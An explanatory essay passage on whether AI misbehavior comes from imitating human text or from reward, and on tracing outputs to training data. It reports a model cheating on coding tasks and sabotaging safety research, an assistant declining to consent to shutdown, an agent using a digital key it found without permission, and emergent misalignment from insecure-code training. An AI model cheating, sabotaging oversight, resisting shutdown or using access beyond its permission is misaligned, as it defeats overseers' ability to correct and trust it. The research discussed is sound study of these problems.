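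Pay rules may remove disagreement among raters before anyone measures it. If a rater loses money for missing an accuracy target, and accuracy means matching an expert's label, she has a reason to guess what the expert would choose. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) found that about four in five expert raters typically gave the same rating to an image. Some of that apparent reliability may come from learning the same guidelines.

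These studies mostly concern offensive, biased or misleading content. People might agree much more that an agent does harm when it deletes a client's only records, but they could still miss the danger if they had only two minutes to read a long list of the agent's commands.

### The people who decide what counts as a safety problem

Other people decide which harms raters look for. The methods used to study raters can also be used to study those people, and *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) applies them to researchers and activists who worry that AI could cause human extinction. Many of them drew on *effective altruism*, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and *longtermism*, which gives great weight to the distant future.

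Ahmed and colleagues examine four activities through which the community formed and passed on its assumptions: online forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. They imagine a student who reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in a campus club, takes a job building language models, and reads safety research on the community's forums in the evening. The people who teach her what the main danger is may also advise her on her career and judge her entry in a competition. Money helped the community grow, including large grants in 2022 from the FTX Future Fund, which the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried backed until his exchange went bankrupt.

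This history may help explain why loss of control attracted prizes and forecasts while few people in the community studied the injuries of data workers. It gives no reason to think that loss of control is unlikely. The strength of Omohundro's argument about instrumental convergence doesn't depend on who published it. Scholars of science and technology also have their own journals, conferences and moral convictions, and somebody could study them in the same way. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that the community's separateness helped it escape some of academia's baggage but perhaps also made it lose some of academia's strengths.

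### What interviews cannot predict

Fieldwork can reveal how people made a rule and which objections they ignored, but it can't show how a model will behave in a new setting. Suppose a researcher interviewed everyone who rated answers or wrote tasks for the storage system, and all of them cared about backups. The model might still have learned something from their combined judgments that none of them would endorse. No interview would reveal whether the model would use a digital key it found in an unrelated file, as the agent at PocketOS did. Somebody would have to test that by leaving a key where the model can find it and watching what it does.

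Interviews with raters could still help the testers choose what to test. If several raters said they never had time to check whether an agent was allowed to use a password, the testers could start by leaving a password where an agent would find it and seeing whether the agent used it without permission.

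## Whether dangerous behavior is inherited from human text or learned beyond it

Suppose the testers leave a password where the storage system will find it, and the system uses it without permission. It may have picked up this habit from human text, because the web contains plenty of stories and forum posts in which somebody borrows a colleague's login to finish a job. Or it may have learned during training that using any access it came across earned a higher reward, even if it had never read about logins. People who hold the artifact view tend to look for inherited habits, while Carlsmith's argument depends more on what training rewards. The developer needs to know which it was, because rewriting the training text won't remove a habit that the rewards keep producing.

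### Which character would do this?

Marks and colleagues give the most developed account of inheritance, which they call the *persona selection model*. A pretrained model assigns probability to a wide range of characters the Assistant might be, including helpful, rude and manipulative ones. Each post-training example, a request paired with a response, raises the probability of characters who would have responded that way and lowers the probability of the others. Training never narrows the range to a single character, so the context can still shift it. If a user fills a prompt with examples of an assistant agreeing to harmful requests, those examples raise the probability of an Assistant who agrees to anything.

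Marks and colleagues acknowledge that the idea has forerunners. In the 2022 essay "Simulators", a writer using the name janus distinguished a language model from the characters it simulates, comparing them to the laws of physics and the objects that obey them. Murray Shanahan and two colleagues developed a similar account in *Nature* in 2023, using the game of twenty questions. A player picks an object and answers questions about it. A chatbot may say it has picked an object when it has not. If the user regenerates the final answer several times, the chatbot may name a different object each time, all consistent with its earlier replies. Shanahan and his colleagues concluded that a chatbot keeps many possible characters open and narrows them down as the conversation continues. Marks and colleagues add a rule for how training changes the odds of each character, so people can use their account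 to predict what a model will learn.

### The insecure-code experiment

In the best-known test case, from 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained the model GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered an ordinary programming request with code that contained a security hole, and didn't mention the hole. When they then asked the model a set of selected questions about other things, it gave malicious answers about a fifth of the time. Some answers said that AI should enslave humanity, an idea that appeared nowhere in the training examples. They named this effect *emergent misalignment*.

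We can use invented numbers to illustrate how persona selection would explain it. Suppose the model starts by assigning probabilities to three characters the Assistant might be. For each flawed answer in the training data, we multiply each character's probability by the chance that the character would have written that answer, then rescale the results to add up to 100%.

| Character | Probability at the start | Chance of writing the flawed code | After one example | After three examples |
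|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful engineer | 90% | 1% | 26% | under 0.1% |
| Careless engineer | 9% | 20% | 51% | 12% |
| Saboteur | 1% | 80% | 23% | 88% |

After one example of insecure code, carelessness is the best explanation. But a careless engineer often writes safe code by luck, so after an unbroken run of security holes, sabotage soon becomes the better explanation. A saboteur would probably also have unpleasant opinions about other subjects, and the model begins to express them.

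Now suppose that the user in each example asks for insecure code, perhaps to teach a security class. All three characters would probably comply. If each has a 90% chance of writing the code, multiplying by that chance leaves their relative probabilities unchanged, and the probability of the careful engineer stays at 90%. Betley and colleagues also tested this version, and the broad malice largely disappeared, although the model had learned from the same insecure code.

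Anthropic found the same pattern in its own training. According to Marks and colleagues, a version of Claude that learned to cheat on coding tasks also sabotaged safety research and expressed a desire for world domination. When the researchers explicitly asked for the cheating during training, that desire went away. They compare this to the difference between a child who learns to bully and one who learns to play a bully in a school play.

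Part of the result may have an explanation that doesn't involve characters. A model trained on bad code only after requests for bad code may simply learn to link the two, and so behave normally when nobody makes such a request. But that link would not predict what researchers at OpenAI found inside an emergently misaligned GPT-4o, which was a pattern of activity that also appears when the model processes quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening the pattern made the model behave worse, and weakening it made the model behave better.

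The effect extends beyond malice. Betley and colleagues trained another model to use archaic names for birds. A person who used those names probably lived in the 19th century, and the model began answering unrelated questions as if it did too, saying for example that the United States had 38 states.

The arithmetic in the table would leave no doubt after 6,000 examples that the Assistant was a saboteur, but GPT-4o still gave ordinary answers most of the time after training on that many. So persona selection seems better at predicting which way training will push a model than how far.

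Rewarding one behavior can teach the storage system others. Raters who preferred finished jobs may have meant only to save customers time. But if the system learned from their ratings that the Assistant is the kind of employee who deletes things without asking, it might also start using other people's passwords.

### What models read about AI

The Assistant is an AI, so the characters it most resembles include the AIs of fiction, many of whom are villains. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 the beginning of a private thought about hiding its secret goal, and the model completed the thought with "making paperclips". Philosophers and bloggers have for years used a paperclip-making AI as an example of a machine that destroys the world by accident. Anthropic's training seems unlikely to have rewarded an interest in paperclips, so the model probably took the goal from those discussions.

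If so, people who write about dangerous AI may be making AI slightly more dangerous. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training language models from scratch and varying the text about AI in their training data. Each model had 6.9 billion weights, which is very small by current standards, and was trained on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary web text. For another, the researchers filtered out most documents that discussed AI or described sinister nonhuman minds such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The filter removed about 9% of the text.

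Two more models received the ordinary text plus about 1% new documents, which other AI models had written in the style of news articles, research papers, film summaries and so on. In one set of documents, AIs facing important decisions behaved badly, while in the other they behaved well, often after considering and rejecting the bad option.

Tice and colleagues then gave the models 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. In one question, an AI designing its own successor can either make it follow the developers' specification or make it appear to follow the specification while secretly being loyal to the AI's own values. They asked every question in eight versions, changing the wording and the order of the options, because small models often choose whichever option comes first.

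They based 2,671 of the questions on articles and similar sources, and had written the extra documents to match those questions. They based the other 1,503 on textbooks and wrote no documents for them, so those questions show whether the lesson carried over to new situations. The table gives the share of misaligned choices, where the AI chose the action its developers would not want.

| What the model read about AI | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
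|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Examples of bad behavior added | 51% | 40% |
| Examples of good behavior added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to the questions without matching documents. The bad examples had a small effect that did not carry over. Choosing at random would also score 50%, so the models trained on ordinary web text or additional bad examples scored close to chance. The experiment supports the claim that ordinary writing about AI weakens a small model's preference for good behavior. It gives less support to the stronger claim that such writing makes a model prefer bad behavior.

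All four models then went through the same post-training. When the researchers told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one that had read ordinary text made the misaligned choice 34% of the time on the questions with matching documents. The model that had read extra examples of bad behavior did so only 21% of the time, although it had been slightly worse than the ordinary-text model before post-training. The model that had read good examples was still the best, at 9%.

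Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behavior may be easier to train out of a model that learned early what such behavior looks like. But timing seems to matter. When the researchers added the bad examples only during the last tenth of the initial training, or only at the very end, the models still made the misaligned choice 42% to 43% of the time after post-training, which was worse than the baseline. The researchers can't fully explain this. They also trained each kind of model only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

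The benefit of good examples was also limited, because it depended on documents about the same kinds of dilemma as the questions. Fiction with admirable AIs, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a steadfast AI companion, helped much less. The good examples did not protect models against emergent misalignment. Average scores on seven tests of general ability also fell slightly, by two to four percentage points.

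Tice and colleagues released their models and data, but no independent team seems to have published a replication yet. The models were too weak to work as agents, so the study measured which answer they chose, not what they would do if given a password. The post-training also left out reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Developers now use such training heavily, and it is where a model is most likely to learn something it did not inherit from human text.

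Even so, this is some of the best evidence that what people write changes how a model behaves, a causal claim that the artifact view needs. It also complicates that view, because the most effective text in the experiment came from other AI models. A developer who follows the advice will be adding several billion words that no person wrote.

### Goals learned from reward

A system can learn to pursue a goal without any characters to imitate. In 2017, DeepMind gave its program AlphaZero the rules of chess, shogi and Go, but no human games. AlphaZero started with random weights, played against itself, and received a reward when it won. It became stronger than the best earlier programs at all three games. We can predict its play very well by assuming that it wants to win, and it learned to play this way without reading about people who wanted to win.

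A language model can already imitate people who pursue goals. Marks and colleagues think further training will usually adapt this ability instead of building a new one, much as evolution turned the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers. Developers mostly reward behavior that a helpful, knowledgeable person might show, so adapting an imitated character works well.

Reward could still produce aims that none of the characters a model simulates has. Suppose a developer rewards a chatbot for keeping people talking. The model might learn to simulate several personalities, estimate when the user is getting bored, and switch to a different one. None of the personalities would be trying to keep the user there. Each might be honest about its intentions, and an examiner who interviewed them all would find nothing wrong, even though the system as a whole would act as if it wanted the user's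 attention.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behavior the Assistant character explains. At one extreme, the model could be an alien creature that plays the Assistant for reasons of its own. Researchers call this creature a *shoggoth*, after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's stories. At the other extreme, the model could be more like an operating system that runs the Assistant but has no aims of its own.

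Two of their observations support different conclusions. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, and it continued the text as though it were part of a programmer's file. This counts against the shoggoth view, because a creature with steady aims of its own would presumably have kept pursuing them even without that formatting.

In the other observation, a user tells Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it will solve a problem about dice if an imaginary coin lands heads, and write a program for poisoning a city's water supply if it lands tails. The text stops just before the user announces the result, and the model has to supply the user's next word. Since the coin is fair, a model that only predicted text should assign the two results about equal probability. Claude wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of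 this test, the pretrained model Claude was made from usually gave each result about half the probability.

So post-training had given the model a preference that affected its output even when it was not writing the Assistant's lines. The Assistant's preferences may have influenced the rest of the text, or the model itself may have acquired a preference. Marks and colleagues do not think the evidence settles which. Most people would welcome this particular preference, but a harmful one could spread in the same way.

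Marks and colleagues also doubt that persona selection will remain as useful an account of model behavior. Developers greatly increased post-training during 2025, and longer training on rewards gives a model more opportunity to learn behaviors that no character in its training text showed. Marks and colleagues had not noticed the account getting worse that year, though they offer this as an impression, not a measurement.

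The forecast *AI 2027* describes a possibility that combines the two sources. A model inherits a character, such as an honest assistant, and heavy training on rewards then slowly changes what the character's virtues mean. It might come to treat a misleading report as a convenient turn of phrase rather than a lie. The storage system could start with a sincere rule against deleting valuable files, then learn to count very few files as valuable because doing so brought more reward. If an investigator asked whether it respected customers' data, it could say yes without contradicting anything it had learned.

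The cheating experiment also suggests that inheritance and reward can combine to produce dangerous behavior. Claude learned to cheat because cheating earned a reward, and the desire for world domination came from what cheating implied about its character. Asking the model to cheat removes that implication but still trains it to cheat. A developer who relied on this method alone could end up with a well-meaning assistant that still does harm, such as deleting customers' records.

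People decide what earns reward, including the experts who write practice tasks and grading rules, but the system finds its own way to earn it. In the boat race that Carlsmith describes, the program learned to drive the boat in circles. The race's designers did not want this, and the program did not need a story about such a boat to learn it.

### Proofs that nobody had written

If models can learn behavior that is not in human writing, they might also learn abilities that are not there. An open problem in mathematics has no published answer, so it is a good test of this and of Farrell and colleagues' view that models do worst in unfamiliar situations.

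On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes how they looked to people in the field. One result was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems it is extremely hard to find even slightly better approximate answers than a standard method gives. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who is married to Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, had worked for years toward proving it. She reported that the proof uses a completely new kind of code with a strange recursive construction, which she called "some alien craziness". She still thought there might be another proof that used a more natural, existing code.

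She also complained that the paper mentioned earlier works without explaining why their methods applied, and that many of its citations were irrelevant. People created the conventions of research papers, and the AI seems to have imitated them badly here. The central construction is much harder to explain as imitation, since nobody had built anything like it.

Results that contradict expert opinion are even better evidence. If you double the width of two large square tables of numbers, multiplying them by the method taught in school takes eight times as much work. In the late 1960s Volker Strassen found a method that takes only seven times as much. Many experts came to believe the best possible figure was about four. OpenAI's October results included a method with a figure of about 4.8, and on November 24 the company proved that no method can do better in the long run. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT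 HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), Aaronson recalls often hearing colleagues express extreme confidence in the figure of four. A system that only repeated the most common opinion in its training data would have given that figure too.

That result came at the end of a week of major proofs made with AI models. Levent Alpöge had used Anthropic's models to prove a generalized form of the Riemann hypothesis, with 17.4 million lines of computer-checkable proof. Aaronson (2026) announced this in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, mocking the phrase "stochastic parrots," which Emily Bender and her co-authors used in 2021 to compare language models to parrots that string likely words together. Three days later, Anthropic and then OpenAI proved a conjecture that computer scientists had regarded since the late 1970s as a warm-up for P versus NP. The two proofs establish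 different bounds, as Aaronson (2026) notes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

A defender of the artifact view can reply that people posed these problems, developed most of the concepts, and built the software that checks the proofs. People were also responsible for much of the earlier progress. Aaronson writes that many of his colleagues had been closing in on one of the October results, and Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists rushed out their own milestone result after hearing rumors of the AI proof.

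All of this is also true of human mathematicians, who learn from earlier work and still get credit for new theorems. These proofs depended on the human record, but they also went beyond it. If "reorganizing what people have written" includes inventing a code that baffles the leading experts, then we can't use the phrase to infer what a model cannot do.

### Faster research and borrowed ideas

AI is also starting to help build AI. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, based on 11 weeks of reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate applies to well-defined tasks and that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

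If the pace has risen from one unit to two, AI's extra help accounts for 0.8 of the two units, which is 40% of current progress rather than 80%. The estimate is also very uncertain. Different ways of analyzing the benchmarks gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and including models from other companies lowered the figure to 1.4. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily check the estimate. Still, if it is even roughly right, a growing share of each new model's ability comes from earlier models rather than directly from people.

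Evidence from office work looks quite different. The research group Epoch AI gave models tasks its own employees do, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded the results by the standards it applies to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the best models scored 65% on average. The following month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard for employees. On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, and had trouble picking out the most important findings. This is much closer to what Farrell and colleagues would have predicted.

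AI can invent an alien code for a famous conjecture but can't come up with a fresh research plan, most likely because a proof has a precise goal and can be checked reliably. A system can try thousands of approaches, including ones no person would have considered, discard the failures and learn from the successes. Nobody can check a research plan in that way, so a model has less to guide it beyond what people have already written. METR's result fits this explanation because it also mostly concerns tasks with clear answers. But nobody has tested the explanation directly, and the gap may shrink as developers find better ways to grade open-ended work.

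If this is correct, AI will go beyond the human record first wherever success is easy to check. Mathematics is a harmless example. Hacking is also easy to check, because an attempt to break into a computer either works or doesn't, and Carlsmith lists it among the skills that bring power. Anyone can see whether the cloud bill fell by a third, but the value of an old folder may not become clear until a client asks for it. A system that learns from rewards for cutting the bill could become very inventive at doing so but remain unoriginal, or simply careless, about what customers might miss.

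### Origin, ability and goals

Knowing where a system came from doesn't settle what it can do or whether it has goals, though people often treat it as if it did. AlphaZero learned from no human games, but it can only play board games, and its only goal is to win them. A large pretrained model learned nearly everything from people and has a very wide range of abilities, but it has no stable goal until somebody gives it a role. The storage system also learned from people, but it pursues a goal with tools.

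Evidence about one of these questions can easily mislead us about another. The 2026 proofs are strong evidence about ability, but a system could prove the Riemann hypothesis without caring whether anyone switched it off afterward. The paperclip answer is good evidence about origin, but it does not show that Claude would do anything to obtain paperclips. Inherited goals are not necessarily weak, either, since a model that learned about ambition from novels and histories could pursue power as persistently as one that learned through trial and error that power is useful.

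The origin of a dangerous behavior matters more when a developer has to fix it. The storage system's developer could train two new versions on the same tasks with the same rewards. For one version, the developer would add instructions explaining that the customer has a full backup and wants old folders deleted without questions, so that deleting a folder would imply nothing bad about the Assistant's character. If this version did not use the testers' password but the ordinary version did, the behavior probably came from the character that the old training had suggested, and the developer could keep the new instructions. If both versions used the password, the developer should look for a practice task that rewarded unauthorized access.

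## Whether a model's output can be traced to the people behind it

Training two versions of the storage system and comparing them can show whether one set of instructions caused a habit. Lanier's data dignity would need a similar answer for every contributor, but training a large model a billion times is impractical. Farrell and Shalizi also rely on tracing in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, where they say that someone with the right access to a model and its training text could trace an output back to individual authors. *Data attribution* methods attempt this, usually without retraining, by estimating how much each training example contributed to an output.

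### Giving one example more weight

An *influence function* estimates how an output would change if one training example counted for slightly more. Statisticians have used the idea since the 1970s. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied it to models from Anthropic. In slightly simplified notation, the classical formula is

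I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

- z is the training example, such as one forum post, and I(z) is its influence.
- θ is the list of the model's weights at the end of training.
- f is the number we want to explain, such as the log of the probability that the model writes a delete command. ∇f(θ) lists how fast f changes as each weight changes.
- L(z, θ) is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts z. ∇L(z, θ) lists how fast that loss changes as each weight changes.
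- H is a table, called the Hessian, that describes how sharply the average loss over all the training data curves around θ. H⁻¹ is its inverse. Where the curve is steep, the rest of the data hold the weights in place, and one more example moves them very little.
- The raised T means that we multiply the first list, entry by entry, with the result of the calculation to its right, and add up the products.

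The minus sign is there because training moves the weights in whatever direction lowers the loss. With N training examples, adding another copy of z changes f by about I(z)/N.

A toy version of the storage system illustrates the formula. Its one weight is an estimate of how many months a folder should sit unused before somebody deletes it. It is trained on three posts that recommend 2, 4 and 6 months, and its loss on each post is half the square of its error, so the best estimate is 4. If we add a fourth post that recommends 10 months, the loss on that post changes at a rate of 4 − 10 = −6. H is 1, and ∇f is also 1 because we want to explain the estimate itself. The influence is therefore −1 × 1 × (−6) = 6, and dividing by the three existing posts gives a predicted rise of 2 months, to 6. Training on all four posts would give their average, 5.5. The prediction is half a month too high because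 the formula assumes a slight change to the training data, and one post in four is a large change. With 3,000 existing posts instead of three, the error would be less than a millionth of a month.

The formula is harder to apply to large models. It assumes that training has found a single best set of weights, but a large network has many equally good sets, and developers stop training before reaching any of them. Grosse and colleagues therefore estimate only how the finished model would change if it learned a little more from z while otherwise staying close to what it already does. They expect this estimate to miss bigger reorganizations that happen during training. The table H is also a problem because it would need a billion billion entries for a model with a billion weights. They replace it with an approximation that is about as accurate as earlier estimates and orders of magnitude faster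 to compute.

### Two guides to the same problem

Measuring the contribution of one training example at a time can give misleading results when sources overlap. Suppose Ana and Ben each post a guide with the same information about restoring a deleted folder, and Chloe posts one about checking for backups. On a test of 100 questions, either Ana's or Ben's guide is enough for a model to get 60 right, and Chloe's adds another 40. If a developer removes only Ana's guide or only Ben's, the score stays at 100. By this measure neither guide contributed anything, yet removing both would lower the score by 60 points.

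The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way around this in 1953. His method adds the contributors one at a time and credits each with the resulting gain in the score. A contributor's *Shapley value* is the average of that credit over every possible order.

| Order of arrival | Ana adds | Ben adds | Chloe adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben, Chloe | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Ana, Chloe, Ben | 60 | 0 | 40 |
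| Ben, Ana, Chloe | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| Ben, Chloe, Ana | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| Chloe, Ana, Ben | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Chloe, Ben, Ana | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| Shapley value | 30 | 30 | 40 |

The values add up to the full score, which makes them attractive for dividing money among contributors. But calculating them exactly requires the score for every combination of contributors. There are eight combinations for three people and more than a million for twenty, so in practice people estimate the values from a sample of them.

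Shapley values do not distinguish an original from a copy, and a faster computer would not change that. If Ben had copied Ana's guide word for word, the table would look the same. If he then posted it again under another name, the three identical guides would be worth 20 points each, and Ben would collect 40 to Ana's 20. The web is full of copies and paraphrases, so before anyone computes a Shapley value, somebody has to decide which documents count as the same work and who wrote it first.

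### A refusal to shut down

Grosse and colleagues applied influence functions to models of up to 52 billion weights, small compared with the largest models of the time. One of their test cases comes close to directly testing Lanier's claim that a chatbot's strange behavior has human sources. In it, a user told an AI assistant that an experiment was over and asked for its consent to being shut down. The assistant did not consent and replied that it would prefer to continue existing and learning.

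For a model with 810 million weights, the most influential passages mostly just shared a few words with this reply, such as "continue" and "existing". One was about Anglican churches in the American colonies, which had grown used to existing under their own authority. Another was about an Israeli government that had lost its majority. For the 52-billion-weight model, the top passage came from Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2010: Odyssey Two*, where the computer Hal tells the crew that it enjoys working with them very much and is sorry they can't stay. The next passage was about a man dying of thirst in the desert while a snake watches him. A third was a darkly comic dialogue between the brain, stomach and bowels of someone with chronic illnesses. These three passages shared few words with the reply, but they were about carrying on when the end seemed near.

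Lanier had told UnHerd to expect something like this, and Hal is a very good example. Grosse and colleagues concluded more generally that a model's role-playing depends mainly on examples or descriptions of similar behavior, which they took as a sign of imitation rather than sophisticated planning.

This explanation is less satisfying than "the bot was parodying a soap opera". A few passages had far more influence than the average one, but the total was spread over so many that no handful accounted for a typical output. The model would probably still have refused if Clarke's novel had been deleted from its training data. The assistant was not parodying the man in the desert in any ordinary sense. The wish to stay alive seems to have mattered, and that theme runs through much of literature and belongs to no particular author. Grosse and colleagues found the same shift toward abstraction in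 larger models for mathematics and programming. If that trend holds, tracing a larger model's output will tell engineers more about what the model has generalized from but identify fewer individual contributors.

The method also had limits that matter for assigning credit. Grosse and colleagues could search only part of the training text. They also used the pretrained model for their calculations, although the assistant that refused had been through post-training, so they could not detect whether raters had encouraged it to talk as though it had a life to lose. Surprisingly, a training passage had much influence only when the phrases related to the prompt came before those related to the reply. A sentence that names a novel and then its author might therefore get almost no credit when a user names the author and the model supplies the novel.

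Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, tested influence functions on several tasks and found that they consistently performed poorly in most settings. They blame errors in approximating the Hessian, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning has converged and, more fundamentally, the fact that a change in a model's weights need not produce a corresponding change in its behavior. This doesn't contradict the earlier work, because Grosse and colleagues checked their estimates against the narrower quantity, not against retrained models. But it does mean that the Hal passage, though a good clue about the refusal, would be a poor basis for calculating what anyone is owed.

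### Searching for the same words

A much simpler approach is to look for the model's exact words in its training text. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for the OLMo models of the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that publishes its training data. It finds stretches of an answer that appear word for word among trillions of training tokens, and does so within seconds. It is this fast because it searches a sorted index, so doubling the text adds only about one step to a search.

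A match proves that the words were in the training data, but not that the matched document put them in the answer. If a model closes a letter with "I look forward to hearing from you", a search will show only a few of the many training letters that contain the phrase. Training text can also influence an answer without matching it. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on moral judgments by an OLMo model with 32 billion weights, and found that little of the output copied training text. Of the tokens that matched, 86% were in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation, and only about 1% in the decision. The decision's share was bound to be small because a decision takes few words, but someone would still learn very little from these matches about where the judgment came from.

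Small edits can hide a source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code whose variables had been renamed. OLMoTrace did well on fragments of seven tokens, which rarely contain a renamed variable. On fragments of more than 15 tokens, it scored about 30 to 45 percentage points below a rival method called HST. (A search scores 100% if it lists the true source first, 50% if it lists it second, and so on.) Each new name breaks a long match into short pieces that many other programs share. A model that had learned a programmer's method and used different variable names would therefore produce much the same search results as a plagiarist who had deliberately renamed the variables.

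Other researchers look for the training documents that caused a model's statement, even if the wording differs. *TRAK* (2023) describes one version of this task, called *fact tracing*, and a benchmark for it. Researchers train a model further on a set of short texts, pick out the facts it gets right only afterward, and test whether a method can find the texts responsible. In 2024 Tyler Chang and colleagues at Google scaled up this search to a model with eight billion weights and more than 160 billion tokens of training text. Their method was better than keyword search at finding passages that changed the model's answer, but keyword search was better at finding passages that stated the fact. Some of the influential passages only taught the model which names are common, or what kind of answer such a question usually has, without stating the fact.

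This result is awkward for data dignity because, even in a simple case, the sources that most influence an answer can differ from those that deserve credit for it. If a model correctly names the architect of a library, most people would want to credit the historian who found that out, but a method that measures influence might give more credit to a telephone directory.

In 2025 Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom published a more accurate method, MAGIC, which predicts the effect of adding or removing training data almost perfectly. It works backward through the whole training run, which takes at least as much computing as the run itself. A developer might use it after a serious accident, at least with a small model, but not to divide up the credit for an everyday output such as a cover letter.

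### Closed data and rewards

All of these methods need access to the training data, which most developers keep private. A contributor can read OpenAI's public summary of GPT-6 Astra's training data but cannot search the data for her own posts. OpenAI could run the search for her, but she would have to trust a company that might owe her money if it found them.

Even complete access would help less with behavior that a model learned from reward. If the storage system learned to delete folders that way, it learned largely from text it wrote itself during practice. An attribution method might identify the practice task responsible, which could lead an investigator to the engineer whose grading rules left out backups. A simple record of the tasks, the scores and who wrote them would probably identify the engineer faster. Similarly, when a developer trains a model on an earlier model's output,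 the investigator can trace behavior back to the earlier model but then has to start again with that model's data.

### The enzyme that two teams found

A dispute over a biological discovery in the fall of 2026 gives some idea of how much attribution could settle in practice. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced on September 23 that Claude had "autonomously discovered" an enzyme system with only high-level direction from the company's scientists. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), about 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours searching a DNA database. The agents started with over 200,000 examples of reverse transcriptase, a type of enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. From these they picked out 3,500 candidate systems, which they then narrowed to 20 written reports.

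One of those reports described a system in viruses that infect bacteria. It consists of a known reverse transcriptase, a partner gene next to it, and a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats. The layout resembles part of CRISPR, the bacterial system that was adapted for gene editing. Nobody yet knows what the new system does.

Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his team had made the discovery first. The team had been sharing its research with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times story. According to further excerpts from that story in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026), Mestre's group had studied the enzymes for four years, had known about the repeats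 for more than one, and had nicknamed the systems "jumbotrons", but had published nothing. He worried that Anthropic had used this information to train later models. He also told the news agency Anadolu, in an interview carried by the Turkish newspaper Sabah as *Yapay zekadan 'çalıntı bilimsel keşif' iddiası* (2026), that Claude had been able to read parts of his Google Drive and Slack messages through extensions, and that the two teams had found the same genes in the same viruses.

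Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing the system, that Claude was not trained on user transcripts, and that its molecular biologists had no access to them. *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026), a CNN report, quotes Mestre as calling the result "essentially the same finding", but he did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had played a larger part in guiding the search than Anthropic suggested.

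Data attribution could help test the suspicion about training. Anthropic, or preferably an auditor with access, could search all of the model's training data for Mestre's drafts, his gene lists and the word "jumbotron". If the search found a draft, Anthropic's denial would be much harder to believe, and an influence estimate might then indicate whether the draft had mattered. If a thorough search found nothing, that would be good evidence for Anthropic but not conclusive, because a search for particular words could miss a paraphrase in text written by an earlier model.

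The search would not show whether Mestre's work had reached Claude in some other way. If an agent had somehow read his files while scanning the database, they would have entered its context without being training data, and only records of what the agents opened would reveal it. Nobody has produced evidence that this happened. Mestre wants AI companies to clearly separate training data from what a model sees while working, and to limit which connected services an agent may reach through controls that outsiders can audit. These changes would make such questions easier to answer.

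The overlap between the findings is weaker evidence of copying than it seems, because the genes and repeats are in the viruses' DNA, where anyone searching carefully might notice them. Similarly, two astronomers who report the same comet have probably each seen it. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer quoted by Bot Mutiny, said that many in his field already knew about these systems. The evidence would be stronger if the agents' notes contained something that Mestre's team had made up or got wrong, such as a nickname or an error in a draft.

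Even a complete analysis of the training data would not settle how autonomous the discovery was, because that also depends on the prompt and database Claude was given, which are not training data. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic's technical report divides the work into a search without human intervention and a later phase in which the authors directed the analysis while Claude wrote and ran the code. Mestre objects that even the search began with a narrow biological question and a dataset that experts had already processed. He told Anadolu that he would call the result AI-assisted science even if Claude had reached it without help from his work.

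Credit is a separate matter from influence. The biologists who worked out CRISPR taught everyone, presumably including Claude, that repeats next to a gene are worth investigating. Their papers may well have influenced the search more than anything else in the training data, yet nobody thinks they discovered this enzyme system. Mestre's unpublished drafts may have had no influence, and he could still deserve recognition as the first to notice the pattern. Scientists have usually decided such cases by who published first, a rule that would favor Anthropic here and doesn't consider influence.

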